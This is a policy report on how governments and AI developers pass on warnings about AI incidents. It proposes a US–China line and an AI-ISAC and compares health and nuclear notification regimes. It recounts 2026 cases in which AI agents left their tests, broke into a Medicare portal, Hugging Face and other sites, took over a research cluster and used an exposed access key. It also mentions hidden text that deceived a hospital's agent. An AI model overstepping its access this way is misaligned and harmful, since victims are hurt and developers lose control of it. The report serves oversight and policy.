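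Governments can keep exchanging routine notices even after relations worsen. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, but said it would keep sending missile launch notices under a 1988 agreement. The two governments had also agreed in 2013 to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres for questions about cyber incidents, which set a precedent for using a missile notification channel to discuss computer intrusions.

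A notice still has to reach the people monitoring for threats. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia's government, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They mistook the rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. A warning about the escaped agent could fail in the same way if it reached China's foreign ministry but not the electricity company's engineers, who would continue to treat the intrusion as an attack.

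The centres are the better model for most messages about AI. The United States and China could begin with test messages and notices of minor incidents, then add advance notice of tests that might produce strange traffic on the open internet. Their leaders would still need a way to talk to each other, which they already have. However, AI incidents are harder to put in a standard form than missile launches. Governments control their own missiles and know the launch date, but they do not control most of the world's AI agents and cannot know in advance when an accident will happen.

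### When nobody answers

The United States and China have had direct lines before, but these have sometimes failed when needed. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, and American diplomats again struggled for hours to get an answer. In 2008, the two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the US defence secretary's request for a call with his counterpart.

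A common explanation for the failures, which had little to do with equipment, is that Chinese officials avoid speaking for their government until the leadership has chosen a position, which may take longer than the crisis allows. China has also cancelled military contacts to signal displeasure, including several in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

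Relations between the two militaries have improved since then. Their crisis communication group met in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026, and the two sides held maritime safety talks in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But the memorandum on accident prevention that Beijing announced after the September summit was still unfinished. Progress was slow amid differing views within the US administration, according to a report cited in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Such meetings are useful, but because officials plan them weeks ahead, they are poor evidence that anyone would answer an emergency call.

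The AI line could avoid part of this problem if the duty officer who answers only has to confirm receipt and pass on a list of internet addresses, which can be done without taking a political position. If either government insists that a senior official approve even the confirmation, the line will probably be slowest in the crises where it matters most.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The developer of the escaped agent might warn other companies sooner than it warned China. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the voluntary agreement of March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. If one member discovers the kind of hidden text that deceived the hospital's agent, it can describe the trick to the other five, which can test their own models and block it before an attacker tries it on them. If a member warns the others that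 its newest model can now plan an attack on a power grid, they know to test for this capability in models they have not yet released.

The Forum has published the categories and the names of the members, but little is public about how often members send warnings, how quickly others act on them, or whether a warning has prevented any harm. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether members report serious failures or mostly things that security researchers already know. The members do not include xAI or any Chinese developer, so the agreement does not cover some of the companies most likely to have the same fault.

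A private agreement can require its members to keep a warning confidential, but it cannot protect them from a court or a competition authority. In the US, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to break antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies legal protection when they share technical signs of a cyber threat, but it lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress first revived it for only a few months. The act also fits some AI warnings better than others. The hidden text in the hospital's document would plausibly count as a sign of a cyber threat, but a finding that a model can help design a pathogen probably would not.

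### A sharing centre for AI

The Forum's agreement leaves out the organisations that use AI. A hospital that finds a dangerous fault cannot use the agreement to report it to the six developers, and the developers don't have to tell the hospital what they learn through it. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which organisations in an industry pool reports of threats, could fill part of the gap. Its analysts look for connections between these reports and send out warnings, usually without naming the victim.

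The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, including hospitals and electricity companies. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from CAISI, the American AI institute. It would cover a wider group than the Forum does, and someone would be responsible for noticing when an unusual case in a hospital resembles one in a bank. However, the plan did not require anyone to contribute, and its focus on security could leave out ordinary accidents.

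A separate centre could also duplicate work, because hospitals and electricity companies in the United States already have their own ISACs. A hospital's security team would probably rather receive one list of warnings than two. The AI centre might do more good by collecting reports from developers and passing warnings to the existing centres than by recruiting every hospital itself. Because it would be an American institution, hospitals in other countries would also depend on its willingness to share with them.

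An AI-ISAC could also help with the US–China line. The Straits Times identifies the lack of private-sector involvement as an important gap in the alert proposal. Developers are more likely to describe an embarrassing failure to a centre they know than to an office that negotiates with Beijing, and the centre could pass on only the facts that the Chinese side needs. But some companies would stop sending confidential reports if they learned that these might end up in Beijing, so the centre would have to tell companies in advance exactly which facts could go abroad.

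### Why warn a rival

A government that warns a rival can gain a good deal, because the rival may stop the damage sooner, is less likely to retaliate, and may later send a warning in return. But the government that sends the warning also admits a failure, exposes itself to blame, and may reveal what its companies' models can do.

Here is a simple way to compare the two choices. Let q be the probability that the rival would discover the escaped agent without a warning, and let H be the harm to the sender if the rival treats it as a deliberate attack. Staying silent then has an expected cost of qH, assuming that the rival always suspects the worst. Let S be the cost of sending a warning, and d the probability that the rival disbelieves it. A warning that the rival disbelieves is especially bad, because the rival now certainly knows about the intrusion and still thinks it was deliberate. Warning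 therefore costs S + dH, and it is the better choice when

q > S/H + d

Suppose, using invented numbers, that H is 20, S is 4 and the rival disbelieves one warning in ten. The sender should warn if the chance of discovery is above 0.2 + 0.1, or 30 percent. If the rival disbelieves half of all warnings, the threshold rises to 70 percent. The formula leaves out the damage an early warning prevents and any goodwill it earns, both of which make warning more attractive.

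A voluntary line will therefore mostly carry news that the rival was likely to discover anyway. An AI agent that breaks into an electricity company leaves traces, so the United States would have a strong reason to explain the intrusion. But China would see no trace of a near miss inside a laboratory, and its chance of discovering one may be close to zero. The channel could be quite good at preventing misunderstandings about intrusions but nearly useless for learning about hazards. Learning about hazards would require reporting duties or a treaty, and Chan considers any treaty resembling arms control very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

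A government might disbelieve a rival's warning that an AI agent has escaped, because the rival would say the same thing if it had been caught in a deliberate attack. The rival could also be using the warning to watch how the other side defends its networks, or to persuade it to pause a promising project. Sending a true warning is risky too, because the recipient might copy the technique it describes. Chinese officials have a further reason to say as little as possible in AI talks with the US. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials value the talks partly for insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

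Evidence the recipient can check in its own logs lowers d, as does a history of accurate messages about small incidents. A rule that a warning is not an admission of fault lowers S, as does a format that leaves out how the model works. In the example, reducing S from 4 to 1 would lower the threshold from 30 to 15 percent.

Keeping the line separate from other disputes would also help. Washington left chip controls out of its proposal, but Bessent and He lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. Using the trade negotiators got the dialogue started quickly because they already met regularly, but technical staff with no tariffs to bargain over would be better for the line's daily work.

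Companies weigh similar risks when deciding whether to warn competitors, but they fear lawsuits and lost customers rather than retaliation. They are also tempted to take warnings from others and send none. The Forum can limit this fairly easily because it has only six members, who can notice if one never contributes. A centre with thousands of members would find this harder and might have to accept that most of them only receive warnings.

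The best argument for the line is that it requires little trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the two sides need only acknowledge that they have vulnerabilities in common. A few trained staff and a secure connection would also cost little compared with even a short crisis between nuclear powers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking, which they can form only while nothing is seriously wrong.

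Sceptics doubt that either government will use the line when it is needed. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, considers the line easily achievable but questions whether the two governments will use it effectively, and he expects little change in their competition. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. A line that one side neglects could also be dangerous. If China expects a warning after every accident and receives none because the developer hasn't yet told Washington, its officials may take the silence as evidence of an attack.

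That danger is a reason to promise less at first. The two governments could state that the line covers only intrusions their officials already know about, and that silence proves nothing. They could then exchange test messages every week and publish the reply times. This would reveal no secrets and would show other countries whether anyone was answering.

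## How information travelled in the incidents of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI had to tell Australia that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website. The company reported it to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days later. Most of the delay came before that report, when OpenAI either didn't know about the break-in or was still checking the facts.

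### The Medicare portal

During an internal test, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines when it got into a website with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Most accounts date this to June 18. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages released on November 23, puts it at about 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time. The model retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

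OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in only when it searched billions of past test and training runs for other misbehaviour after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Its security team had recorded the Medicare case by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on September 10. That was 83 days after the break-in in either country's time. The usual count of 84 days mixes an American date with an Australian one.

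OpenAI learned of the break-in up to 54 days after it happened, and sent its email at least 29 days after that. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied in Australia, OpenAI would have had to report by about August 15, 26 days before it sent the email but still eight weeks after the break-in.

The email described a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia handled it as a vulnerability report. Although the agency has a security centre that works around the clock, its staff found the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. After a weekend, they began checking whether the flaw was real. On September 15, they confirmed it, rated its impact as low and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. They took the portal offline that evening. The responsible minister's advisers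 heard about the flaw on September 17. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on September 19.

Services Australia did not think to contact the AI Safety Institute until a ministerial adviser asked about it by text message. The agency's security team had concentrated on its job of confirming the flaw, fixing it and looking for other damage, but the institute was best placed to ask whether the same model had entered other systems. A briefing for the minister on September 18 stated that the breach had no regulatory implications, but six days later the government ordered a review of its laws.

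Officials also wanted to control when the public found out. On September 18 the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent. By then the portal had been offline for three days, so secrecy was less justified than it would have been while attackers could still use the flaw. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on September 24.

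The Australian government's first account was incomplete. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. According to a later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, adds that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

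### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between July 11 and 13, during tests of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on July 20 and announced the link on July 21. OpenAI's account gives no separate date for when it told Hugging Face.

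For several days, Hugging Face could see the damage while the developer held the records that explained it. The hospital with the overdoses was in a similar position, but Hugging Face was better placed because it had the expertise to recognise an intrusion and a public platform to announce it.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they were not supposed to. On July 5, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, but the leaders who handled it did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI fixed some weaknesses and resumed the tests, and the attack began within a week. Governments could not have warned anyone about these signs, because the signs had not reached the right people inside the company.

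On August 26 OpenAI published a full technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. This was the first account available to outsiders that did not come only from the companies involved, and it appeared 37 days after OpenAI's discovery.

The publicity helped uncover other cases. It prompted the search in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach. Anthropic told Australia's parliament that it had also gone back through hundreds of millions of transcripts. This is good evidence for sharing incidents early, even when the first victim has already dealt with the damage.

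### Other late disclosures

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The breaches dated back to April, according to a July report by Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

In September, Google confirmed a similar case from May, in which its Gemini model reached the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. The Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life), which has only two sentences on the case, calls it the first known example of an AI leaving a test and entering real systems. That seems wrong, because Anthropic's breaches began earlier. Any claim that an incident is the first of its kind depends on what companies have chosen to disclose.

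Sometimes outsiders found the evidence first. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report describing about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this.

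OpenAI then released six more reports on September 16 about misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. In one, a model used somebody's exposed access key without permission while answering a question about earnings in a California county. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates OpenAI's discovery of the incident to May 25, almost four months before the report. The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia about it six days earlier. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also disclosed incidents months late, but gives no dates.

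### The delays compared

A dash in the table means that the cited company statements and news reports don't give the date. "Discovery" means discovery by the AI's developer.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to the victim | Notice to a government | Publication | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 19 (June 18 in the US) | By August 12 | September 10 | September 10, because the victim was a government agency | September 24 | Event to discovery: up to 54; discovery to notice: at least 29; notice to publication: 14 |
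| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19; linked to Hugging Face on July 20 | By July 21 | — | July 16 by the victim; July 21 by OpenAI; full reports August 26 | 5, 10 and 46 from the start of the attack |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | — | — | — | July 30 | 91 to 120 from the earliest breach |
| Google's three breaches | May | — | — | — | September | 93 to 152 |
| UK AI Security Institute's report | Test runs of July 25–28 | — | — | The institute is part of the government | Early August | Roughly one to two weeks |
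| German wiki | — | — | — | — | September 4 by researchers; September 5 by OpenAI | Unknown |
| OpenAI's six reports | One in October 2025; others unclear | May 25 to August 9, for the five with known dates | — | — | September 16 | 38 to 114 from discovery |
| New South Wales government | Around the start of October | — | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours, because the victim was a government | By October 6 | Up to 2 before notice |

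In five of the eight cases, there is no public record of anyone notifying a government. Anthropic's and Google's breaches, which affected six organisations in total, may have led to confidential reports, but the public cannot tell whether any government knew before the news came out. The only clear notices went to governments that were victims of the incidents.

The British report was much quicker than the companies' disclosures, but the comparison is not quite fair. Staff studying a test can write about it as soon as it ends, whereas a developer searching billions of old runs first has to find the problem.

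### Which laws and bodies played a part

Australia had no law that required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Such disclosures were up to the companies, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. California's SB 53 applies to OpenAI, but the breach probably did not count as a critical safety incident under that law, because it caused no death or injury and nothing public suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI itself.

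The Hugging Face attack is more likely to have triggered a legal duty. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack met each condition, but if it met both, OpenAI had until about August 4 to report it to California.

OpenAI has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. For this attack, the deadline would have been around July 25. OpenAI could argue that the main model was internal and that it had never put it on the European market, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Reports under both sets of rules are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed any.

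The same rules might have covered the Anthropic and Google breaches, but too little is public about the harm and the victims to be sure. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that the wiki posts fit none of the EU categories neatly, because they caused no obvious security breach or serious harm. They were still a sign that agents could act outside their instructions for a long time without anybody telling the public. A rule that covered near misses would have been more likely to catch them. No public reporting duty appears to have applied to the British institute's test runs.

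No international body appears in the public record of any of these incidents. Australia belongs to the network of AI institutes, but the network had no agreed procedure for passing on a warning. Australia's institute was among the last offices in Canberra to hear. By October OpenAI had separately notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An international registry could have compared those cases and told governments which kinds of website the agents tended to enter.

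Thailand's national computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, passed on news of the Hugging Face attack with useful advice on protecting systems. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* cites the trade publication Dark Reading as its source, so the information reached Thai organisations through a journalist instead of another government.

### Two cases under the escalation criteria

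The criteria Gomez and colleagues proposed in April give a more complicated answer than Services Australia's low rating. The table applies them to what an assessor with OpenAI's information could have known on the day OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach and on the day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face.

| Criterion | Medicare, September 10 | Hugging Face, July 20 |
|---|---|---|
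| Cause | AI caused the breach, according to its developer | AI caused the attack, according to its developer |
| Scope | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Immediate triggers | None | Possibly loss of confirmed control |
| Pattern | Probably related to Hugging Face | Probably related to cases not yet found |
| Harm | Minor | Serious, but probably below level 4 |
| Spread | One country, or two if grouped with Hugging Face | Servers in several regions; countries unclear |
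| Permanent harm | None known | None known |
| Near miss | Probably not severe | Could have become severe, and other developers have similar agents |
| Outcome | Discard alone; escalate if grouped | Escalate on a cautious reading; otherwise alert |

On its own, the Medicare breach should probably be discarded. The portal held no personal records, Australia took it offline within a week of the email, and the harm was not spreading to other countries.

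Grouping the Medicare breach with the Hugging Face attack changes the outcome of the assessment. The breach came 23 days before the attack, within the 30 days that the criteria allow for incidents with a shared technical cause. OpenAI has said that the agents in both cases were looking for answers to their test questions in ways it did not intend. If that counts as a shared cause, an assessor would consider the incidents together, find confirmed harm in Australia and the United States, and escalate. But Services Australia could not have established a shared cause from the email, because it needed to know which model was involved and how that model had behaved elsewhere. Only OpenAI had that information.

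The Hugging Face result depends mostly on the word "confirmed". OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, so it could still shut its agents down. But by then the agents had gained control of one of its research clusters, and for days the company had failed to notice what they were doing. A cautious assessor would have escalated until OpenAI could show that it had stopped all of them. A less cautious one would still have sent an alert, because other developers were testing agents with similar abilities. No government has announced doing either.

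### The Australian inquiry and the rapid review

On October 6, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft appeared before the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI. Altman declined to attend and sent OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. He said staff had used the public inbox because they saw a technical problem and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both decisions make sense to an engineer, but OpenAI already knew the most important fact, that its agent had been inside a government system, and could have sent the details later.

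He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A law requiring only victims to report breaches would therefore have been little help. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had looked for similar cases in Australia and found none. Outsiders cannot check this without access to Anthropic's records.

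OpenAI is reviewing its tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). More late notices are therefore likely, and some victims could hear about a break-in a year after it happened.

The committee does not appear to have published findings by early December. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the committee had obtained a statement from the Australian Federal Police, who had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

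The government's own rapid review went further. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) asked for advice on reporting duties, how officials should escalate AI incidents, and what companies should tell them. They also linked the review to Australia's work on common global standards for incident reporting. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations but kept the report itself secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Other countries can therefore copy the proposed remedies only without seeing what the reviewers thought had gone wrong.

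News reports disagreed about what Australia had decided. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to tell the government immediately when their models went rogue. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the recommendations Australia accepted create no duty and set no start date. The wording quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) supports EconoTimes, because the recommendation was for the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. The prime minister's promise was firmer, but the legislation is not due in parliament until 2027.

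Two of the recommendations could conflict. One would protect developers who promptly disclose incidents and near misses, much as Australia already limits how its cyber agencies may use what companies tell them. Another would make it a criminal offence for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. If a report could become evidence for a prosecution, a company's lawyers might advise it to delay reporting. Parliament could reduce the conflict by protecting the report itself while leaving prosecutors free to find their own evidence, and by making it an offence to hide an incident.

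### What companies have changed

OpenAI now promises to notify victims before it fully understands an incident. Kwon said OpenAI monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use, and that this had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government of another break-in within 48 hours. This is a large improvement on the Medicare case, but it is a single example reported by the company. The monitoring probably matters more than the promise, because OpenAI cannot notify anyone of a break-in it has not noticed.

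OpenAI's framework for publishing misalignment cases, introduced on September 16, is weaker. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable. A break-in at a foreign government's website would probably be treated as complex. The framework mainly covers publication, so a victim could learn of an incident from the news unless OpenAI keeps its separate promise to notify.

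OpenAI has said it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, and it and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting. For now, a foreign government depends on the developer to find the incident, decide that it matters and send the report to the right address.

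## What health and nuclear warning systems offer

OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to a public inbox, not to an office responsible for AI incidents. Governments dealt with this problem for nuclear accidents in 1986 and for disease outbreaks in 2005. Both systems have duty officers, a fixed set of questions and a central office that passes warnings on. They have worked fairly well for dangers that somebody recognised and was willing to admit.

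### How the health rules work

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement among 196 states. They took their present form in 2005, after China waited about three months to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about SARS. The earlier rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they didn't require China to report SARS. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text.

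Each country's focal point sends urgent messages to WHO, passes warnings to hospitals, ports and ministries, and collects information from them. Britain's focal point needs approval from the health ministry before it reports a confirmed case of the most serious diseases, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. It may talk to WHO earlier if doctors strongly suspect such a disease but have no laboratory result.

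Annex 2 of the regulations helps officials decide what to report. Countries must always notify WHO of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For any other event of possible international concern, including one with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
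4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the country has 24 hours from the end of its assessment to notify WHO. It should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, so a warning could reach WHO three days after reaching the national authorities and still be on time. If officials know too little to answer the questions, they should still consult WHO in confidence.

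The questions work best for obvious cases. In 2009, researchers asked every focal point to judge ten invented events, and about three-quarters replied. Typical agreement was 80 percent for the six events that most respondents considered notifiable, but 55 percent for the other four. Two countries could easily have made different decisions about the same borderline event.

WHO can collect news stories and other unofficial reports without waiting for a country to come forward, then ask the government concerned to verify them. The government has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information it has. If it refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows. Otherwise, WHO generally doesn't share a country's notification with others until there is an international emergency, confirmed international spread or another strong reason to share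 it.

WHO's director-general decides whether an event is an international emergency. An emergency committee of outside experts advises him, but he can overrule it, as he did in July 2022 when he declared mpox an emergency although most members were opposed. A declaration allows him to issue temporary recommendations, which are not binding and expire after three months unless he renews them.

### One outbreak through the four questions

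On May 5, 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). The table applies the four questions to what officials could have known that day. The answers are an illustration, not Congo's own assessment.

| Question | Evidence on May 5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | High mortality, with four health workers dead within four days | Yes |
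| Unusual or unexpected? | Nobody had identified the illness | Yes |
| International spread? | A busy mining area in a province that borders Uganda and South Sudan | Yes |
| Travel or trade restrictions? | Hard to judge until somebody identified the illness | Unclear |

The event therefore qualified for notification ten days before a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the cause as Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the more common Ebola virus. Congo declared an outbreak the same day, May 15. Two days later the director-general determined that it was an international emergency, as WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records. The emergency committee did not meet until May 19.

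*WHO says Ebola outbreak began months before declaration* (Nibramich, 2026) reports that genetic sequencing dated the start of the outbreak to February, and that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid. The virus had therefore spread for 66 to 93 days before the alert, whereas the declaration of an international emergency came only 12 days after it.

allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026) describes several causes of the delay. The rapid test that Congo used most could detect the common Ebola virus but not this one, so the first samples came back negative. Two samples collected on May 3 and 7 did not reach Kinshasa until May 14. Congo's health minister said that people in the affected community had thought the illness was mystical and had not raised the alarm. Oxfam blamed aid cuts for weakening the surveillance itself.

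By October 6 the country had 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 confirmed deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Nobody can say how many of these deaths an earlier alert would have prevented, since armed conflict and the lack of an approved vaccine also hampered the response. By then, however, countries knew what to look for. Kenya confirmed an imported case, and WHO learned of it on October 5, the day the patient died.

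### Late reports and punished reports

The rules on unofficial reports proved useful at the start of COVID-19. On December 31, 2019, WHO found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. It asked China for verification on January 1 and received an answer on January 3, about a day later than the regulations allow. The emergency committee was divided when it met on January 22 and 23, and the director-general declared an emergency on January 30.

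An independent panel set up by WHO later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by January 22. But the panel was at least as critical of how governments responded. Many did little in February after receiving the warning, so a faster alarm would have helped only the countries prepared to act on it.

Governments also delay because honest reports can cost them money. South Africa told WHO about the omicron variant of the coronavirus on November 24, 2021. Within days, Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa, and South Africa complained that they were punishing it for good science. Dutch laboratories then found omicron in samples taken on November 19 and 23, so the variant was already in Europe when South Africa reported it. The regulations require countries to have scientific grounds for such restrictions but set no penalty for breaking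 this rule.

The fourth question in Annex 2 seems odd because a country has to report an event partly on the ground that others may punish that country. The requirement makes some sense, since foreign officials about to close a border need reliable information more than anyone, but it doesn't protect the reporting country.

### The 2024 amendments

In January 2022 the United States proposed changes to the regulations, and other countries proposed hundreds more. The amendments they agreed on in June 2024 add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that spreads widely, overwhelms health systems and disrupts societies. Each country must also name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. Annex 2 now explicitly includes clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, such as the one in Wuhan. The amendments also change "may" to "should"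 in the provision on WHO sharing information about a country that refuses its help.

The amendments took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025. They were due to take effect a year later for four countries that had rejected an earlier change to the procedure, and those countries had until March 2026 to opt out. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, as did a few other countries, including Italy. According to Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025), the Trump administration argued that the amendments could interfere with American sovereignty and did too little about political influence on WHO, especially from China. WHO's director-general replied that the organisation cannot order lockdowns.

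Countries that reject an amendment remain bound by the older text, so two versions are now in force, both with the same basic duty to notify. This is untidy but probably better than losing those countries altogether.

A new committee of member states, which first met on August 31, 2026, is meant to help countries carry out the regulations. Its draft terms of reference describe "collaboration and peer-learning approaches", which suggests it will advise countries rather than enforce the regulations. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, object that the draft would leave governments with too little control over WHO's staff.

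### Notification after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on April 26, 1986. The Soviet Union evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next day but told no other country. On the morning of April 28, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials found nothing wrong at their own reactor, so they checked the wind to work out where the radiation had come from. Moscow confirmed the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

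Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later. If radioactive material from an accident could cross a border in amounts that matter for safety there, the country where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any country that may be affected. The duty covers private companies under that country's jurisdiction as well as state plants. The country first reports the time, place and nature of the accident, then adds the likely cause, the amount released, the weather and the protective measures taken as this information becomes available.

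The convention does not require states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said they would report these voluntarily, a compromise that might also suit military AI.

Messages go to the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, which has staff on call at all hours. The centre checks that a message is authentic, asks questions about it and passes it on through a secure website. Countries also practise using the system, and in June 2025 more than 70 took part in an exercise simulating an accident at a Romanian power station.

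The convention has had a mixed record. Japan informed the IAEA of the trouble at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on the day of the 2011 earthquake. But the following month, South Korea complained that Japan had released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea without warning it first.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments in the region whether they were responsible, and none said yes. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source. The radiation was too weak to endanger people in Europe, so Russia may not have had a duty to notify even if the scientists were right. The case still shows how little the IAEA can do when no government accepts responsibility.

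### Sharing near misses between power stations

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and shut off the emergency cooling, but noticed the mistake in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake could be disastrous elsewhere, but the warning never reached other plants. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with a similar reactor, and about half its core melted.

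The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience to pass on lessons like this one. National regulators submit reports on unusual events, including near misses, with an analysis of the causes and of what others should check. Only participating countries can read the full reports, so an operator can describe an embarrassing mistake without press coverage. Since 1989, operators have also inspected one another's plants through their own association, WANO, and kept the results private.

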